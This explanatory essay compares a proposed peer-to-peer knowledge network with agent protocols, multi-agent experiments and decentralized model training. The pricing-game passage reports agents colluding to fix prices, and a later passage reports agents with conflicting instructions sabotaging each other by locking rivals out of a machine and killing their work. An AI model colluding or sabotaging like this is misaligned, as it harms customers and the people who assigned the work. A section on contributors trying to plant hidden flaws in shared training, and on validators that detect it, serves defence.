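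Mahoney expected people to build the specialists, which was one reason his network needed so many participants. Drexler's system could build its own, so a single company could in principle own all of it. Drexler's argument supports having many specialised parts much more than it supports having many owners. Language models have also made specialists cheaper than either scheme required, since a developer can often create one by giving a general model instructions and a few tools.

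### Why a network might be cheaper

Tomašev and colleagues argue for the patchwork mainly on economic grounds. They say most tasks don't need a frontier model, and businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. They expect demand for cheaper models to produce countless specialised agents, and routers that send each task to a suitable agent. AGI would then be a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents rather than a single machine.

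Suppose a frontier model does a task for $1, while a specialist charges 5 cents and succeeds nine times out of ten. If failures are easy to spot, you can try the specialist first and use the frontier model only when it fails. The average cost is

$0.05 + 0.1 × $1 = $0.15,

which saves 85 cents. But somebody has to find the specialist, explain the task to it and check the result. If that costs more than 85 cents, it is cheaper to go straight to the frontier model.

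Falling prices shrink the saving. If both prices fall 13-fold in a year, the rate Roodman and Bye found, the saving drops to 6.5 cents. Tomašev and colleagues reply that a specialist may still be slightly cheaper. That's plausible, but a slightly lower price helps only if dealing with another owner also gets much cheaper. A company with a million identical tasks can check a specialist once and spread the expense over all of them, while someone with a single unusual question has to bear the whole expense for one answer.

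Tomašev and colleagues accept that a lot depends on these transaction costs. If the costs stay high, agents will form few connections and the patchwork will take longer to appear. If common standards bring them close to zero, use could grow faster than anyone's ability to make it safe.

Companies can already save money by dividing work between models from a single owner. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* describes two arrangements that Anthropic recommends. In one, the expensive Claude Fable 5 plans the work and several copies of the cheaper Sonnet 5 carry it out. This gave 96% of Fable 5's performance at 46% of the cost on a test of finding information on the web. In the other, Sonnet 5 does the work and gets advice from Fable 5 about once per task, which gave 92% of the performance at 63% of the cost on a programming test. Because Anthropic owns both models, the customer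 doesn't have to vet an unfamiliar company.

### A gardener's request in 2026

Two protocols now do part of what Mahoney wanted his protocol to do. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to connect agents to one another. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may contribute as much to general ability as the individual agents' skills do.

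Suppose the gardener with brown rings on her tomato leaves photographs them and asks an AI assistant to identify the disease and order a treatment. Mahoney's network would have passed her question from peer to peer until it reached a specialist in plant diseases. Now it goes to one company's model, which can probably identify the fungus on its own.

The model has no information on whether blight is spreading in her district this week, so it needs a tool. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and describes each one, including its inputs, in ordinary language. The assistant's software gives the model these descriptions, and the model chooses a tool and writes a request containing her postcode. The server looks up the local warnings and returns them as text. The assistant usually works from a list of servers that the user or the company has already approved, whereas peers in Mahoney's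 design would have used past messages to find gardening knowledge.

To buy a spray, the assistant might contact a shop's agent. Under A2A, the shop publishes an "agent card", a small file at a standard web address that lists what its agent can do and how to connect to it. The assistant sends a task, and the shop's agent can report progress, ask what size of bottle she wants and return a receipt. The shop's agent doesn't have to reveal which model it uses or what is in the shop's database.

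The assistant can learn from the card how to talk to the shop, but it still needs a directory or a search engine to find the shop among hundreds of others. The big search companies can therefore keep control of the index, which Mahoney wanted to take away from them. MCP and A2A mostly cover what happens after the assistant has found the right expert, while his protocol was mostly for finding one.

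The assistant also has to decide whether to trust the shop. An encrypted web connection shows that the card came from the shop's own address, which is similar to what Mahoney's signatures would have proved, but it doesn't show whether the spray works. Mahoney's messages were public, so any peer could have examined the shop's record. Conversations between two agents are normally private, which most customers would prefer, but other agents can't learn from them.

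Finally, she has to pay. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets a customer sign a statement of what the agent may buy, which the shop and the bank can check. Mahoney expected senders to pay peers for a high ranking. Here the buyer just pays the seller, though a directory could still charge shops for a place near the top.

Many owners have connected something to the network. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 public MCP servers in December 2025, a year after it released the protocol. But that count is a poor measure of use, since a student's abandoned experiment counts as much as a bank's server. Agents still tend to use other agents as tools, sending a request and getting back a result. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described true multi-agent systems, in which long-lived agents with their own goals deal with each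 other as equals, as still in their infancy.

### Rules for dealing with strangers

Tomašev and colleagues propose rules for a market in which agents trade with agents they don't know. Each agent would have a cryptographic key, registered in a central directory and linked to its owner's legal identity. This would fix a serious weakness of Mahoney's design, in which one person can set up a thousand supposedly independent peers that all recommend each other. But Mahoney wanted to avoid a central directory, and whoever runs it can decide who takes part.

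They would also make an agent deposit a bond before it takes on important work, and forfeit the money if it cheats. Suppose cheating brings a gain G, the chance of getting caught is p, and an agent that gets caught loses both the gain and the bond B. Cheating doesn't pay on average if

B > G × (1 − p) ÷ p.

If cheating would gain someone $500 and has a 50% chance of being caught, the bond has to exceed $500 to deter it. If the chance is only 10%, the bond has to exceed $4,500. A large company could deposit that much for each of a thousand jobs at once, but the retired agronomist in Mahoney's network probably couldn't. Bonds therefore make strangers safer to deal with, but they favour owners who already have money.

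Another proposal is close to Mahoney's view that the average piece of information has negative value. An agent would pay a fee to add text to a shared database, based on how much of that text the database already contains. The fee would be high for text that is 95% redundant and low for new, verifiable information. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that repetition is sometimes useful, so the fee would have to vary by problem.

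A market of agents also needs competition, which Mahoney relied on to drive out bad peers. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game, where each sold the same product and tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even with no way to talk, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. These agents all ran on Anthropic's models, and a market with a wider range of models might be more competitive.

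### When several agents beat one

The patchwork hypothesis assumes that agents can do more together than separately. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers together.
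- In a centralised team, a lead agent divided up the work and checked it.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debated with one another.
- A hybrid team had a leader but also let members talk directly.

The single agents and the teams had the same tools and the same limit on total steps. The results below are average success rates.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
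| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Routine office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Typed computer commands | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
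| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

The teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average across all the tasks, but much better at financial analysis, because it splits easily into separate parts. One agent can read the regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations. A single agent had to do these one after another and didn't do any of them thoroughly enough.

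The Minecraft tasks don't split well among agents. A single agent made a wall of diorite, a type of stone, in three steps. It looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe, another check supplies that every agent could already see, and a third craft the wall. The team used up much of its allowance writing messages about the job.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time. This rule is rough, since their full formula explains only a little over a third of the variation in results, and two of the six tests used only 20 tasks for each combination of model and team. If the rule is right, better models make teams less useful for any given task, so a patchwork might be temporary. But people tend to give better models harder tasks, where teams may be useful again.

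Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service, using six fairly small models and about 7,950 simulated conversations. In each team, one agent talked to the customer, another used the company's database and a third advised on the company's policies. When the amount of text the agents could generate was limited, the teams' success rate averaged 28 percentage points below a single agent's. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, the teams' rate was still 13 and 22 points lower. Without the limit, the teams at best matched the single agent, and they generated 5.5 times as much text.

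Unusually, the agent that planned the work for the teams in this study never saw the descriptions of the database tools. When the database agent was ordered to change records, it followed the order exactly only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi had planned to fix this and repeat the experiment, but they reported the original design instead. Some of the 28-point gap therefore reflects poor organisation, and a better-organised team might have lost by less.

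Other teams do better partly because they use more computing. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search and creates other agents to carry out parts of it in parallel. According to t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv*, the system beat a single agent by more than 90% in Anthropic's own tests but used about 15 times as many tokens (fragments of text) as an ordinary chat. Yang and Shi cite an experiment in which Tran and Kiela gave teams and single agents the same allowance for thinking. The single agent won or tied at every allowance except the smallest.

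Anthropic's researchers had more success with a team that could organise itself. They asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs and gave them a forum to coordinate the search. The agents built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. The team found 266 flaws while writing 27 million fragments of text, or about ten flaws per million fragments. Agents working separately found 21 flaws while writing 6.5 million fragments, or about three per million.

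The comparison favors the team, because the separate agents had to stay within the core of each program and about half of the flaws the team found were outside it. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable within the core. The separate agents also found nine flaws that the team missed. The experiment also shows that copies of a single model can specialize without different owners or different training.

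### When each agent knows something different

We can learn little about Mahoney's network from most of these experiments, because every agent in a team ran on the same model and could get the same information, while his peers were supposed to have different knowledge. Anthropic ran one test that comes closer. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts given to all four favoured the wrong option, but each agent was also given facts that the others didn't have, and these favoured the right option when combined.

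A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models only 17–36%. The weaker groups did worse than a coin toss because they settled on what everyone already knew and ignored or never heard the decisive facts. An expert in Mahoney's network could likewise have the right answer and still fail to change the outcome.

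Even at 85%, the chance of getting all four such decisions right in a long project is only about 52% (0.85^4). Giving all the facts to one agent would be better where their owners allow it. Owners often won't, because the facts are confidential or because they charge for them, and a network is more useful in those cases.

Agents in a network also have to cope with false reports from other agents. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could catch the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing well about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Nobody had warned the agents that a scout might be unreliable, whereas peers in Mahoney's network would expect that possibility.

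Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents starting work on a game gave their version of the code the same name. Suppose an agent answers a type of question correctly 80% of the time. If five agents make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 94% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 80% of the time and costs five times as much as using one agent. Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that agents may be copies of one model, because copies are less likely to work against each other. That may be true, but copies can also learn less from one another.

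Copies of an AI work against each other when their instructions conflict, which will often happen when the copies have different owners. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about the others. They soon began sabotaging one another by locking rivals out of the machine and running scripts that repeatedly shut down the rivals' work. Agents running on Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs. With two older models, most runs ended in a lockout or never settled.

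### Teams that check proofs

Agent teams have had some of their best results in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. Mathematicians have since been working on a version that a computer can check, which must spell out even the steps a human reader would find obvious. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents completed one in 11 days in August 2026. It has 13 million lines and relies on 29,500 intermediate theorems.

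The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done. The team succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform designed by researchers at Columbia University. It keeps a map of every theorem and the theorems it depends on. If theorem C depends on A and B, one agent can prove that C follows from them while two others prove A and B, so none of them has to understand the whole proof. Each theorem also has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search for results to reuse.

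The agents wrote about six billion fragments of text. BusinessToday's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* gives the price of Claude Fable 5.2's output as $40 per million fragments, so the text would cost about $240,000, plus a charge for everything the agents read. The article also reports that 1,000 agents running on Fable 5.2 later did the same job in 30 hours. That is about nine times as fast, with perhaps 20 times as many agents, so some of the extra agents probably spent time waiting or repeating work.

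The start-up Axiom Math used a similar approach on the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,650 pages that covers much of algebra and geometry. Its agents turned the text into about 16 million lines of computer-checked code. Many results depend on earlier ones, so the agents had to keep all those connections intact. An Axiom employee quoted in Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* says the company set up a loose hierarchy and let the agents find tasks for themselves.

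These projects are strong evidence for dividing the work, but not for dividing the ownership. At Anthropic, the researcher Tianyi Peng gave occasional instructions about which theorems were urgent, and a single company supplied all the agents. Axiom trained its own models for mathematics. OpenAI had 10,000 agents working together on a famous mathematical problem, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and encourages them to reach goals together, so even the ability to cooperate can come from one laboratory's training.

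Mathematics is also unusually easy for strangers to work on together. A program called Lean checks each proof, so an agent can safely use a stranger's theorem. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group behind Prove2Me, says people and AI agents can work on its projects in parallel. Anthropic's researchers tried this on a small scale with three personal Claude subscriptions. The agents worked together entirely through Prove2Me and took three days to prove in Lean the known result that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

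This is probably the closest working system to Mahoney's network, even though all the agents were copies of Claude. Anyone with a subscription could contribute a proof, and nobody would need to know their reputation because Lean checks the proof. Most paid work has no comparable check. If an agent puts an expense in the wrong tax year, for example, the firm may not learn of the error until a tax inspector finds it.

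### A thousand owners and three models

Suppose a thousand firms each run an agent on the network, and 900 of them rent one of the same three models. The three companies that supply those models then provide nearly all of the network's general ability. If one company changes its model, hundreds of agents start behaving differently on the same day. The 900 agents also add little knowledge beyond what is already in the three models, apart from what their owners have told them.

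The information owners give their agents can be important, though. A model may know more tax law than any accountant, but it can't see a firm's invoices or file its tax return without permission. A hospital may let an agent answer questions about its patients but refuse to release their records. The gardener's order needs a blight-warning service, a shop and a bank as well as a model. Further training won't give the model the shop's stock figures from last night or the authority to spend her money.

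This is a good reason to expect many owners on the network, but it applied equally before AI, when the gardener needed the shop and the bank to order by telephone. Mahoney made the stronger prediction that people with special knowledge would supply the intelligence itself. But in the gardener's case, the blight service supplies a map and the model works out what it means for her tomatoes.

The owners of data could still earn much of the money. If several models can read an invoice equally well, a firm can switch between them, and competition keeps their price low. If only one hospital has treated enough cases of a rare disease, any model used for that disease will depend on the hospital's data. The gardener's shop is in a weaker position, because an assistant can order the same spray from dozens of other shops, and the assistant's maker can charge them all for referrals. Open-weight models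 help both the hospital and the shop by letting them run an agent that nobody can withdraw, although someone else still had to pay to train the model.

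## Training one model on computers across the internet

The 900 firms that rent one of three models could in theory jointly train their own model on machines they already have. Many owners would then share in making the intelligence, as Mahoney predicted, and none would have to buy a data centre.

Ed Porter worried in 2007 that home connections were too slow for AI, and for ordinary training he was right. In the simplest arrangement, every machine holds a copy of the model and reads a different batch of text. Each machine calculates how its batch should change the parameters and sends those changes to the others. They all apply the average of the changes, which keeps the copies identical, and start on the next batch. A large run can take 100,000 or more of these rounds, called steps. In a data centre, the chips update one another several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized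 training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

### Four hours for one step

A model with 100 billion parameters needs a change for each one. At two bytes each, the changes take up 200 gigabytes, or 1.6 × 10^12 bits. A connection of 100 megabits per second sends them in

1.6 × 10^12 ÷ 10^8 = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours.

Over 100,000 steps, a machine would spend 51 years just sending data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

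Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, say that the links between machines in a data centre carry tens of gigabytes per second. At 50 gigabytes per second, sending the same 200 gigabytes takes four seconds, or less in practice, because each machine usually holds only part of the model.

### Training apart and averaging later

Most of this traffic turns out to be unnecessary. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, let groups of chips train separately for long periods. Each group, or site, has fast connections inside it but only a slow one to the other sites. A round works like this:

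1. Every site starts with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains on its own share of the text for 500 steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site compares its parameters with the ones it started from, which gives its total change over the 500 steps.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
5. An "outer" update applies the average to the shared parameters, and every site starts the next round from the result.

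Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50, and two sites move it to 0.56 and 0.52. The average change is 0.04, so a plain update makes it 0.54. DiLoCo's outer update also has momentum, so if earlier rounds raised the parameter too, the new value is a little higher than 0.54.

The 100,000 steps in the example now need only 200 exchanges. At 4.4 hours each, these take 37 days instead of 51 years, so a run that needs three months of computing would finish in a little over four months.

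This harms the model surprisingly little. Douillard's team measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model has to choose between, so lower is better. Eight sites using DiLoCo reached 15.02, while ordinary training with the same time and computing reached 15.30. Doing all the work as one long sequence of steps reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Exchanging changes every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made perplexity only 2.9% worse. However, the largest model in these tests had 400 million parameters.

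More sites also make the method less efficient. Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the amount of computing by 1.5. If that trend continued, training across 10,000 sites would take six times as much computing as training in a single data centre to get the same result.

The sites can also send less in each exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest in each. Each change sent took 2 bits for its rough value and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of the 65,536 needed to send all of it at two bytes per number. In the example, this shrinks 200 gigabytes to 2.7, which takes less than four minutes to send. Each site saves whatever it didn't send and adds it to its next set of changes, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually gets sent.

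### The largest runs

The table shows four attempts to train a language model from scratch over the internet. The computing figures are rough estimates that assume six operations per parameter for each token of training text, except the figure for Pluralis-8B, which its developers measured.

| Run | Parameters | Fragments of text | Operations | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants, up to 14 at once |
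| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with the hardware, up to 20 at once |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | Anyone with the hardware, about 60 at once |

INTELLECT-1 is a model from the company Prime Intellect, trained by participants who each had eight H100s. They trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent about eight minutes exchanging their changes to the model. The finished model scored only 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%, but Epoch AI estimates that it was about as capable as an ordinary model trained with a similar amount of computing.

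For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used the internet for reinforcement learning instead. This suits slow connections better, because most of the work is writing attempts at problems, which a machine can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. More than 800 machines contributed attempts, using four times as much computing as the machines that adjusted the parameters. But Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, a model that somebody else had already trained. It then trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting.

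Consilience was the first large training run on Psyche, a network built by the company Nous Research. *Democratizing AI* announced Nous's plan to train it on 20 trillion fragments of text. When Lidin and colleagues tested a version trained on 1.2 trillion, it scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing. Nous had deliberately left out the usual final stage of training on high-quality text, which raises test scores, so training over the network may not have caused the low score. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous said the run had proved what it was meant to prove, and that it would move on to smaller experiments and to improving other companies' models. One result was Hermes 4.3, based on a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that 24 machines in scattered data centres trained it as fast as a centralised system would have, and that it beat a centrally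 trained version on a set of tests.

Covenant-72B is the best evidence that the approach can work for a fairly large model. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and *ImportAI 449* (2026) calls Covenant-72B a model that people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

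Lidin's team reports that participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then needed only 70 seconds to exchange their changes to the model, with download speeds limited to 500 megabits per second. These figures are hard to reconcile, because each participant had to download about 2 gigabytes from each of up to 19 others, which would take ten minutes at that speed. The limit probably applied separately to each of a participant's eight chips, for a combined 4 gigabits per second, which is unusually fast for an internet connection.

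0G Labs (2026) also challenges Covenant's claim to the record, saying that it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025 using technology it developed with China Mobile. In March 2026 it began retraining the model in public and promised to publish the parameters this time.

### How far behind the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing that went into the largest frontier models. But the computing used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

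The first trend doesn't seem to have lasted. Another year of 20-fold growth would have produced a training run of around 10^25 operations by the end of 2026, and there is no sign of one. Covenant-72B used less than a twentieth as many operations, a total within the range Epoch AI had already given for earlier runs.

The frontier may be closer than Epoch AI assumed, though. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so Covenant-72B's total was at least 1/200 of theirs. The gap in ability is much wider than one would expect from that ratio, because Anthropic also has better methods and had the chips to run the experiments that produced them.

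Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide, many of which probably sit idle for long periods. It is unclear how much of this computing power a network of volunteers or small businesses could attract. The largest volunteer computing project so far is Folding@home, which simulates proteins for medical research. At its peak, it could have done 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to train a model like GPT-4. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a frontier training run. Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth probably won't stop internet training from reaching the frontier, but that developers using it are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade.

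Training runs across the internet haven't yet used more computing than a small company could rent. At $140 million for 10^26 operations, the price worked out earlier for H100s, Covenant-72B's computing would cost about $670,000 in a single data centre. That is roughly what Goertzel budgeted each year for hardware and an office. A model needs at least as many operations when it is trained on pooled machines, and usually more. Pooling saves money only if the owners would otherwise have left the machines idle.

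### Too big for one machine

In DiLoCo, every site holds the whole model. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, and training stores several more numbers for each parameter. A good gaming card has 24 or 32 gigabytes. Covenant therefore expected every participant to have at least eight B200s, which are newer data-centre chips than the H100. Even at the H100's price, eight would cost $240,000, so the participants can't have been hobbyists with a spare computer. Most presumably owned or rented machines in data centres.

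Volunteers have trained smaller models on ordinary hardware. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a community that finished a training run in 22 days. The same run would have taken more than three months on a standard eight-chip machine.

Pluralis Research, a company that wants contributors to own the models they train, split Pluralis-8B into seven stages of four to six layers so that small machines could train a larger model. Each piece of text passes through one machine per stage, and the corrections travel back along the same route. Avraham and colleagues compressed the data passed between stages about a hundredfold. To keep their copies closely matched, machines that hold the same stage average 5% of their parameters in the background every 20 steps, covering all of them in 400 steps.

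The run lasted 40 days in May and June 2026, and contributors supplied 330 machines in total. Per unit of computing power, the network processed text at 63% of the rate of a comparable H100 cluster, and the model predicted text nearly as well as one trained centrally. The method should suit larger models better, because widening a model increases computation faster than it increases network traffic. But at this run's speed, 10^26 operations would take about 350 years.

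Pluralis allowed only consumer and workstation cards and one modest data-centre card, but many of the machines were probably rented servers rather than people's gaming computers. Half of the machines had more than 500 gigabytes of ordinary memory, while a home computer might have 32. Half also had download speeds above 700 megabits per second. Pluralis itself ran all the machines for the first and last stages, which supplied 30% of the computing, and four machines at each stage in between.

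### Strangers in the network

Machines also fail in data centres. Meta's largest Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. But Meta could replace a broken chip and restart from a saved copy, while a stranger's machine may leave permanently. During the Pluralis run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The software sent text around missing machines and averaged whatever arrived in time. When a large group left at once, the model's predictions got worse but recovered within a few thousand training steps.

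Cheating is harder to deal with. A participant could submit random numbers, copy somebody else's work to collect a reward, or try to give the model a hidden flaw. Covenant used a program called a validator, which applied a participant's changes to the model and measured whether its predictions improved on a small sample of text. Each participant had to train on particular text, so if the changes helped more with other text, the participant had probably copied them and got a negative score. Covenant also scaled down unusually large changes so that one participant's changes couldn't overwhelm the rest.

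This catches useless work more easily than subtle sabotage. Nous Research considered having two machines do the same work and comparing the results, but chips round their arithmetic slightly differently, so two honest machines won't agree exactly. A strict test would penalize honest people, while a loose one would let an attacker push the model a little in the same direction at every step. Doing everything twice would also waste half the computing. Nous called practical verification an open problem.

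Pluralis relied more on controlling which machines could join. A central service checked each machine's speed and memory and whether its software was unmodified, assigned it to a stage, and issued a signed pass that other machines could verify. The service could exclude a machine that caused trouble by refusing to renew its pass. This is sensible, but it let the company decide who took part in a network that was supposed to belong to everyone.

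### Who pays the contributors

At this scale, Pluralis had more applicants than it had room for. Applications came from 612 internet addresses, and 404 of them never got in because the run was nearly always full. People may join a 40-day experiment out of curiosity, but a frontier run would need thousands of times as much computing, and the owners of that much hardware could rent it to someone else.

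Covenant rewarded its participants through Bittensor, the market in machine intelligence whose designers had worried about collusion. *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (The Block, 2026) reports that Covenant left the network in April 2026, a month after the report on its model came out, and accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of still controlling it. Covenant said that he had suspended the new tokens going to its part of the network. Steeves replied that he had no power to do so, according to *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (The Block, 2026). Bittensor's token lost 15% of its value on the news. Anyone paid a fixed number of tokens for computing would have earned 15% less for the same electricity bill.

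Tokens also need a source of value. Covenant published its model's parameters, so anyone can use the model without paying the people who trained it. Pluralis hopes to solve this by splitting the model so that no contributor ever has all the parameters. Customers would then have to pay the network to run it, and the contributors could share the income. But in its own run, Pluralis had machines at every stage and stored the saved copies, so it could have put the pieces together itself. Users of a model that nobody can download also depend on whoever runs it.

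Earning money whenever somebody uses your contribution is close to what Mahoney wanted, but he expected contributors to supply knowledge, and these contributors supply computing power. All the machines in the Pluralis run learned from the same public collection of educational web pages, so a retired agronomist would have contributed as much as a teenager with the same graphics card.

### One owner with many data centres

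Large companies are also interested in these methods, mainly because few places can supply several gigawatts of electricity to a single site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training by one big company across its own distant data centres from community training over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt training run could use a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, though Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt data centres first.

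This is a much easier problem. The company can fill its sites with identical chips and lay its own fibre-optic cables between them. It doesn't have to check its own machines for faked results, and it pays for everything from one budget. It can also put a complete copy of a very large model at each site.

DiLoCo began at Google, which is still working on it. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a version from a team across Google DeepMind and Google Research. Every improvement the team publishes helps groups like Covenant and Pluralis, but it also helps companies that already have the chips, and Google could one day own all of a training run that spans a continent.
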